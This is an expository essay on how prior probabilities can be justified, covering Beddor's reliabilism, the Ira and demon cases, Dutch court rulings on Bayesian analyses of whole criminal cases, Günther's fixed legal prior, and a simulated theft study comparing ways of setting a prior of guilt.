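Beddor thinks a prior can be justified even if its holder has no grounds for trusting its origin, as long as it does in fact track the world. The idea comes from *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it tends to be true across relevantly similar situations. Ramsey judged habits by a similar standard, but he thought it meaningless to ask whether people's initial credences were justified. Beddor applies the standard to exactly those credences, in four steps:

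1. Measure how accurate a credence would be in a given situation, for example as 1 minus its squared distance from the truth.
2. Take all the situations that are relevantly similar to the person's own.
3. Average the credence's accuracy over these situations to get its *reliability score*.
4. Count the prior as justified only if its score is high enough. Beddor suggests that the threshold is the highest score the person is capable of achieving on that topic.

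Treat the sisters' credences as initial ones, and suppose there are ten relevantly similar situations, in six of which the brother succeeds:

| Prior | Accuracy if he succeeds | Accuracy if he fails | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The best prior is 60%, the share of similar situations in which he succeeds. Beddor proves that the most reliable prior always spreads credence evenly over the relevantly similar situations and gives zero to everything else. This is a version of the principle of indifference in which the list of possibilities depends on the world rather than on a person's choice of variable. It also follows that incoherent credences can never have the highest overall score.

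On this account, both sisters fall short of the ideal, but both may still be justified if neither can do better. The ideal is the same for both because they live in the same world, but it would be different for people in another world, even if they had the same evidence. The account therefore doesn't satisfy uniqueness as Meacham defines it, since evidence alone doesn't determine what a person should believe.

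Beddor judges later credences by how people reached them. If two detectives with the same evidence both believe the butler is guilty, one after careful thought and the other after flipping a coin, only the careful one is justified. When a person has the ideal prior and always knows what they have learned, Bayes' rule is the most reliable way of updating available to them. If the prior is bad, following Bayes' rule can make things worse.

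### Ira and the demons

Beddor's test case is a man called Ira, who is coherent but certain that the Moon is made of green cheese and that goblins control all puppies. If coherence is the only requirement, Ira is rational. Under Bayes' rule, he must even remain certain whatever he learns, as long as it is logically consistent with those beliefs. Banning complete certainty would not help much, since Ira could be 99% confident instead.

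The reliability test rules out both versions of Ira. In a world like ours, the Moon is rock in all the similar situations, so certainty that it is cheese scores 0 and a credence of 99% scores about 0.02, while a credence of 1% would score 0.9999. The test also rules out a version of Ira who becomes less confident that the next emerald will be green each time he sees a green one, because in worlds like ours most unobserved emeralds are green.

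Suppose Gwen and Ben have the same initial beliefs, including that the world is roughly as it appears. Gwen is right, but Ben lives in a world where an evil demon makes appearances misleading, and they are misleading in all nearby worlds too. If each is 99% confident in appearances, Gwen scores 0.9999 and Ben scores about 0.02. Ben's prior is therefore unjustified, even though he could not notice any difference between himself and Gwen.

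Many people find this unfair to Ben. Beddor mentions two replies without choosing between them. One is that Ben's prior is unjustified but he isn't to blame for it. The other is that only situations with normal conditions for forming beliefs are relevant, which excludes demons, so Ben is justified. The same choice arises if a benevolent demon turns the Moon into cheese to suit Ira, who becomes justified if nearby worlds count but not if only normal ones do.

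Counting only normal conditions gives the verdicts most people want in both cases, but it requires a definition of "normal" that isn't just "conditions in which sensible priors do well". Schwarz, in *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*, raises a similar problem with a less fantastic example. If the Moon landings turned out to be a hoax, the conspiracy theorists would have been right, but their belief would still have been irrational on our present evidence. Schwarz concludes that rational priors can't be those that are accurate in the actual world and nearby ones. He suggests calling a prior rational to the extent that it agrees with our own, and admits that this is a peculiar position.

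The sisters can't use reliability as a guide either. Neither sister can observe the other situations in which their brother might have succeeded or failed. They could look up how many people who have stopped smoking for a month are still not smoking a year later, but that would be new evidence, and someone would have to decide which people were similar enough to him to count.

### Two conceptions of justification

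Some of this disagreement may be about what it means to justify a credence. De Canson distinguishes two conceptions. On the *telic* one, which most Bayesians adopt, a credence is justified if it relates in the right way to the aim of inquiry, such as accuracy or successful action. The accuracy and Dutch book arguments are telic, and so is Beddor's proposal. On the *poric* conception, a credence is justified if the person's means of inquiry warrant it. (The names come from Greek words for an end and for the means to one.)

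Beddor's proposal looks weak on the poric conception. If the hopeful sister's number happens to be more reliable, but neither reason nor observation shows her this, then her means of inquiry don't favour it over her sister's. De Canson thinks the same is true of every credence about the unobserved. This view is more permissive than most permissivists want, because it implies that both sisters are as justified as anyone could be, and so is a person who knows nothing about a coin but is 99% sure that it will land heads. De Canson accepts this conclusion but calls subjectivism "in many ways, a terrible predicament".

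## A disputed case: the prior probability of guilt in a criminal trial

A criminal court has to convict or acquit. If two judges who have read the same file may rationally hold different priors, the verdict could depend on which of them hears the case. Dutch courts have had to rule on Bayesian analyses of entire criminal cases, apparently before courts anywhere else, and legal scholars are still arguing about the rulings.

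### Who supplies which number

The Netherlands Forensic Institute has reported its findings as likelihood ratios since about 2005. Mackor (2025), in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole*, gives the example of a shoe print. An examiner may conclude that the findings are "much more likely" if the suspect's shoe made the print than if another shoe of similar size and profile did. The institute uses this phrase for ratios between 100 and 10,000.

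The examiner doesn't say how probable it is that the suspect's shoe made the print, because that depends on a prior, and the prior depends on matters outside the examiner's field, such as where the suspect was that night. The court has to supply the prior, judge the strength of evidence that no expert has measured (such as most witness statements), and combine everything. Judges often misread the likelihood ratio as the probability that the print came from the suspect. Mackor compares this to confusing the probability that a cow has four legs with the probability that a four-legged animal is a cow.

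Suppose the DNA profile of a stain at a burglary matches a suspect, and one person in a million shares that profile. The likelihood ratio is then about one million. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, describe two ways in which the police might have found the suspect, and the answer depends heavily on which one it was:

| How the police found the suspect | Prior that the stain is the suspect's | Posterior |
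|---|---|---|
| 500 metres from the scene soon afterwards, with no alibi | 1 in 100 | 99.99% |
| By searching a national database, with no other link to the city | 1 in 10 million | 9% |

Counting people confirms the second posterior, though it looks surprisingly low. Among ten million people, one left the stain and about ten others share the profile by chance, so someone known only to match is one of about eleven candidates.

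Each prior is defensible if it is based on a reasonable estimate of how many people could have left the stain, and either side can dispute that estimate. If the defence shows that a festival had brought 5,000 people to the area, the first prior should fall to about 1 in 5,000 and the posterior to 99.5%. If the prosecution shows that the burglar must have been one of 50,000 local people, the second prior should rise to 1 in 50,000 and the posterior to 95%. Judges also have to avoid counting a fact twice. If they have already raised the prior to 1 in 100 because the defendant was near the scene without an alibi, they can't use that fact again as evidence. The posterior also concerns only the source of the stain, not guilt, since a person's DNA can reach a place innocently.

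Leaving out the prior is worse than choosing it roughly. *Combatting Bayesian Criticism* (Hampson, 2026) cites the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two babies had died. Expert testimony emphasized how rarely two babies in one family die of sudden infant death syndrome. But a mother killing both her babies is also extremely rare, perhaps even rarer, and the court needed to compare the two. It convicted Clark, and a later court overturned the verdict.

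### The Dutch rulings

Courts convicted six young people over the 1993 murder of a woman in her son's restaurant in Breda. When the Court of Appeal in The Hague reviewed the convictions, the prosecution submitted a Bayesian analysis of the whole case by the physicist Frans Alkemade, which supported the defendants' guilt. Alkemade's hypothesis was that at least some of the six were involved. Henry Prakken, whom the court had asked to respond, objected that this could be true even if any particular one of them was innocent.

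In October 2015 the court found the six guilty again, without relying on the analysis. According to *Update on the use of Bayes in the Netherlands Appeal Court* (2015), the court accepted Alkemade as a qualified expert but considered the method too controversial. In the passages Mackor translates, the judges wrote that scientists disagreed on whether the method was reliable for complex cases, in which many findings depend on one another. Experts also disagreed about which findings to include, how to estimate the prior probabilities, and what expertise this required.

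Later courts reached similar conclusions:

- In 2016, the defence in another case submitted a calculation by the philosopher Ton Derksen, which suggested that the defendant was probably innocent. The District Court of Zeeland-West-Brabant set it aside because the result depended largely on Derksen's own selection and assessment of the evidence. The judges allowed that the method might help if applied correctly, but held that the question of guilt did not lend itself to probability theory.
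- In 2017, the Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch refused to appoint Alkemade as an expert in a different case, because the method's reliability was still uncertain.
- In 2018, the same court rejected Derksen's reports on appeal. It wrote that numbers create an appearance of objectivity, that a prior can only be a subjective estimate, and that "this subjective probability cannot be tested objectively".
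- In 2020, it explained that forensic institutes agree on using Bayesian methods to assess forensic evidence, and that the controversy concerns whole cases.

Mackor thinks the courts confused the method with particular uses of it. The 2018 judges also claimed that the method treats all the evidence as independent, which is true only of a simplified version. Their remark about testing is harder to answer, because nobody can check a prior of guilt against an outcome. But the same objection applies to the ordinary way of deciding cases, since a judge's unquantified conviction can't be checked either. Dutch law requires judges to be convinced by lawful evidence and gives them little guidance on how to weigh it.

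Mackor agrees with the outcome of these rulings for a different reason. Anyone who models a whole case has to choose the hypotheses, the relevant evidence, the connections between the pieces of evidence, and all the probabilities. An outside expert who makes these choices is in effect doing the judge's job. Stevens and Meester, a lawyer and a mathematician, also think the 2016 court was right to see Derksen as doing this, and right to accept that a Bayesian analysis might help judges.

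### The replies to Mackor

Mackor worries that reliable statistics are often missing in criminal cases, so the court's estimate of the prior is necessarily subjective. *Quaestio facti*, which published the article, printed several replies in 2026.

Bozza and colleagues, who follow de Finetti, argue that a judge can always assign a prior probability, even without statistics, because a probability describes what a person knows. The judge can find the number by comparing the hypothesis with a draw from an urn, much as D'Agostini does. In their view, the number isn't arbitrary, because it has to cohere with the background information and the parties can dispute it once the judge has stated it. They see more danger in leaving the prior unstated.

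The urn test shows only that the judge has a credence, and the cheese believer could pass it too. The requirement to fit the background information rules out 1 in 100 for the person from the database. This requirement is much stronger than coherence with the probability axioms, which permit both numbers. So this defence of using a prior succeeds when the case contains facts to base one on, such as the number of people nearby. When it doesn't, the parties can challenge the judge's number but will have little to replace it with.

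Openness also requires someone outside the judges' private deliberation to see the number. Mackor suggests that judges first reach a preliminary view in the usual way, then check it in private deliberation by drawing a Bayesian network with the court's forensic adviser. This diagram shows which hypotheses and pieces of evidence depend on which others. Drawing it would prompt the judges to ask, for instance, whether two witnesses had talked to each other, because independent statements count for more. If the network's result differed from their first view, they would check both for mistakes.

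Spaić (2026), in *What Goes Around Comes Around*, replies that the objection to experts applies to judges too, since judges would have to make the same contestable choices with less technical skill. If the adviser guides those choices, an expert is again shaping the outcome, but less visibly than one who submits a report for the parties to attack. Spaić also asks what the check is for. If the network's result matches the judges' first view, it adds little, and if it differs, Mackor gives no rule for deciding which to follow.

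The claim about choices seems too strong. Judges who use no model still have to decide which facts matter and how they are connected, and they have the authority to do so. A check can also be useful without a rule for settling every conflict. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets two totals learns that at least one is wrong, even before knowing which. But the point about visibility is good, and it also affects the argument from openness. The parties can't contest a prior that the judges discuss only in private, so judges who want the benefits that Bozza and colleagues describe would have to publish it in the ruling.

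### A prior fixed by law

Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, wants to remove the judge's discretion. The argument starts from the cost of mistakes. Let a correct verdict cost nothing, acquitting a guilty person cost 1, and convicting an innocent person cost *s*, which grows with the punishment. If the judge's credence in guilt is p, the expected cost of convicting is (1 − p) × s and the expected cost of acquitting is p. Convicting is better when

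p > s / (s + 1).

Günther then sets the prior at 1 minus this threshold, as an interpretation of the presumption of innocence. The prior odds are therefore 1 to s, the odds needed for conviction are s to 1, and the evidence as a whole must have a likelihood ratio above s². To illustrate, Günther counts every three years in prison as one unit of s and uses the Dutch maximum penalties, taking 30 years for murder:

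| Crime | s | Threshold for conviction | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 10 | 91% | 9% | 100 |
| Shoplifting | 1.35 | 57% | 43% | 1.8 |

A court could then convict a shoplifter on evidence less than twice as probable if the defendant is guilty as if innocent, which few people would accept. Günther offers the figures only as a proof of concept, and a different measure of severity would change them.

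The case for a fixed prior is that verdicts should not depend on small differences between judges. In Günther's example, a judge with a threshold of 90% reaches 91% from a prior of 13% but only 84% from a prior of 12%. This exaggerates the effect, because the example keeps the overall probability of the evidence at 10% for both priors, although that probability should fall with the prior. With the same likelihoods, a prior of 12% leads to just over 90%, so the judge would still convict. But a prior of 11% leads to 89%, and under any threshold, some judges who almost agree will reach different verdicts.

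Günther rejects priors that come from counting possible culprits, because different reference classes give different numbers, and because a suitable class could push the prior above the threshold before the court had heard any evidence. But ignoring the count can make courts far too confident. Suppose a murderer in a city of ten million left his DNA at the scene, about ten other men in the city share his profile, and there is no other evidence. If eleven courts each tried a different one of these men with a prior of 9%, every court would be 99.999% sure that its defendant was guilty, and ten of them would be wrong.

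The rule determines Günther's prior, so it is not arbitrary in the sense that any number would do. But as a belief it would be groundless, because the length of a sentence has no bearing on whether the defendant committed the crime. It makes more sense as a rule about how much evidence a court should demand. Societies have good reasons to adopt such rules, but those reasons concern the harm of punishing innocent people, not the probability that this defendant is innocent.

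### "Justified subjectivism" and its critics

Forensic scientists had already disagreed in a similar way about their own numbers. In *The meaning of justified subjectivism*, Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues defend personal probabilities that rest on all the relevant data and knowledge available, and that the expert can explain. They agree with their critics that an expert may not simply declare a coincidental fingerprint match practically impossible. Similarly, European guidelines allow experts to use their experience where published data are missing, but require them to document it so that others can audit it. Under these guidelines, an expert who lacks the knowledge to assign a likelihood ratio should not evaluate the findings.

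Kristy Martire and colleagues object that a court can't judge how much a belief is worth from its sincerity alone. Geoffrey Morrison wants methods whose performance researchers can measure and whose results others can reproduce. Biedermann and colleagues answer that courts should ask for the grounds of any probability, subjective or not, and that experiments are sometimes impossible. Their example is the case against Barry George for shooting the television presenter Jill Dando, in which police found a single particle of gunshot residue in George's coat pocket a year after the murder. Researchers could not realistically stage a series of shootings and check the coats a year after each one. The experts judged the particle equally probable whether or not George was the killer, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.

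Both sides have a point, and they are often talking about different kinds of evidence. Where researchers can run tests, as in comparing voice recordings, an expert who relies on experience alone gives the court weaker evidence than it could have had. In the Dando case, the alternative to the experts' judgement was the judgement of people who knew less about gunshot residue. A prior probability of guilt is more like the residue evidence, because no laboratory can test it.

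### A simulated theft

But researchers can test ways of choosing a prior in a simulation, where they know who is guilty. In *Evaluating Methods for Setting a Prior Probability of Guilt*, Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues simulated 200 people moving between eight shops, where one person stole a wallet. In each of 1,000 runs they put three suspects on trial: the thief, a randomly chosen innocent person, and the innocent person closest to the scene. The evidence was whether anyone had caught the suspect in the act, whether the suspect ended up with the wallet, and whether a camera had recorded the suspect at the scene. Having the wallet was weak evidence because the thief sometimes dropped it and somebody else picked it up.

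They compared three priors:

- The *population prior* treats everyone as equally likely to be the thief, so it was 1 in 200.
- The *legal prior*, which the legal scholar Christian Dahlman proposed, is a fixed 1 in 100 for every defendant.
- The *opportunity prior* counts only the people who could have reached the scene as easily as the suspect. If there were 20 of them, it is 1 in 20.

With a threshold of 95%, the results were:

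| Prior | Thief convicted | Innocent bystander convicted | Random innocent person convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 489 of 1,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 0 |
| Legal | 13 of 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The population prior did about as badly as the legal prior at convicting thieves. The legal prior evidently led to a conviction only in the roughly 1.3% of runs in which someone caught the thief in the act. A suspect who had the wallet and appeared on camera had only a 70% probability of guilt under the legal prior, but usually more than 95% under the opportunity prior. The same combination of evidence led to the two wrongful convictions, which occurred when fewer than 25 people could have been at the scene.

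The opportunity prior did better because it used more information, which the researchers could supply exactly. Real courts have to estimate how many people were nearby, and if they count too few, they will convict more innocent people. The prior also assumes that a crime took place, and that the court knows where and when. Police usually charge people because there is already evidence against them, rather than picking bystanders at random, so innocent defendants in real trials are more likely than the simulated ones to have had the wallet. The simulation therefore supports using facts about opportunity, but its error rates don't carry over to real trials.

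### What varying the prior can show

Bozza and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis to check whether other priors would change the verdict. They write that strong evidence, such as DNA in paternity cases, can lead to the same conclusion whether the prior odds are 1 to 2, 1 to 1,000 or 1 to 1,000,000. That depends on how strong the evidence is. With a likelihood ratio of one million, these prior odds give posterior probabilities of 99.9998%, 99.9% and 50%, and 50% is too low to convict.

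A real case shows another limit. In *Casing the Joint*, van Leeuwen and Hampson modelled a Dutch supermarket robbery as a network with 51 nodes. They started from a prior of 1 in 10,000, a rough estimate of the number of men in the area who owned guns. The robber's gait, his car, phone data and other evidence raised the probability of guilt to 94%, and the defence's evidence lowered it to 78%. A witness then raised it to 99.8%. She had at first recognized only the robber's accent, but after learning who the defendant was, she identified the robber as her former partner. Applying the same likelihood ratios to other priors gives roughly these results:

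| Prior | Without her identification | With her identification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3% | 83% |

With her identification included, any prior between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 gives a probability of guilt of 98% or more, so the choice of prior seems to matter little if the court trusts her. In the network, her identification was 141 times as probable if the defendant was guilty as if not, which van Leeuwen and Hampson themselves thought was too high. If a court gave it no weight, the choice of prior would matter a great deal. A sensitivity analysis that varies only the prior can therefore make a verdict look safer than it is, because the likelihood ratios may be just as subjective.

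Stating and varying the numbers led the two researchers to doubt the weight of this witness's testimony and to notice that their network gave the defendant's gun no weight. But they could compare the network only with their own intuitions, and they point out that when the network and their intuitions disagree, either could be wrong.

A forecaster who makes mistakes of this kind can eventually discover them by comparing forecasts with the weather, but judges rarely learn whether their verdicts were right. Courts overturn some convictions, usually years later and only when someone has found new evidence or a flaw, and wrongful acquittals come to light even less often. Conviction rates don't help either. Dutch courts convicted in about 90% of cases in 2021, but because verdicts can be wrong, this figure doesn't measure how many defendants were guilty. Using it as a prior would also violate the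 presumption of innocence, since evidence with a likelihood ratio of just over 2 would take the judge from 90% to 95%.

Researchers can test examiners on shoe prints of known origin, and investigators can check an estimate of how many people were near a shop against phone records or camera footage. These checks can improve the likelihood ratios and the counts used to set a prior, but they can't show whether the judge was right to treat everyone in the count as equally likely to be the culprit. One judge could start every burglary case with a prior of 1 in 100 and a colleague with 1 in 10,000, and both could retire without learning whose prior was more accurate.
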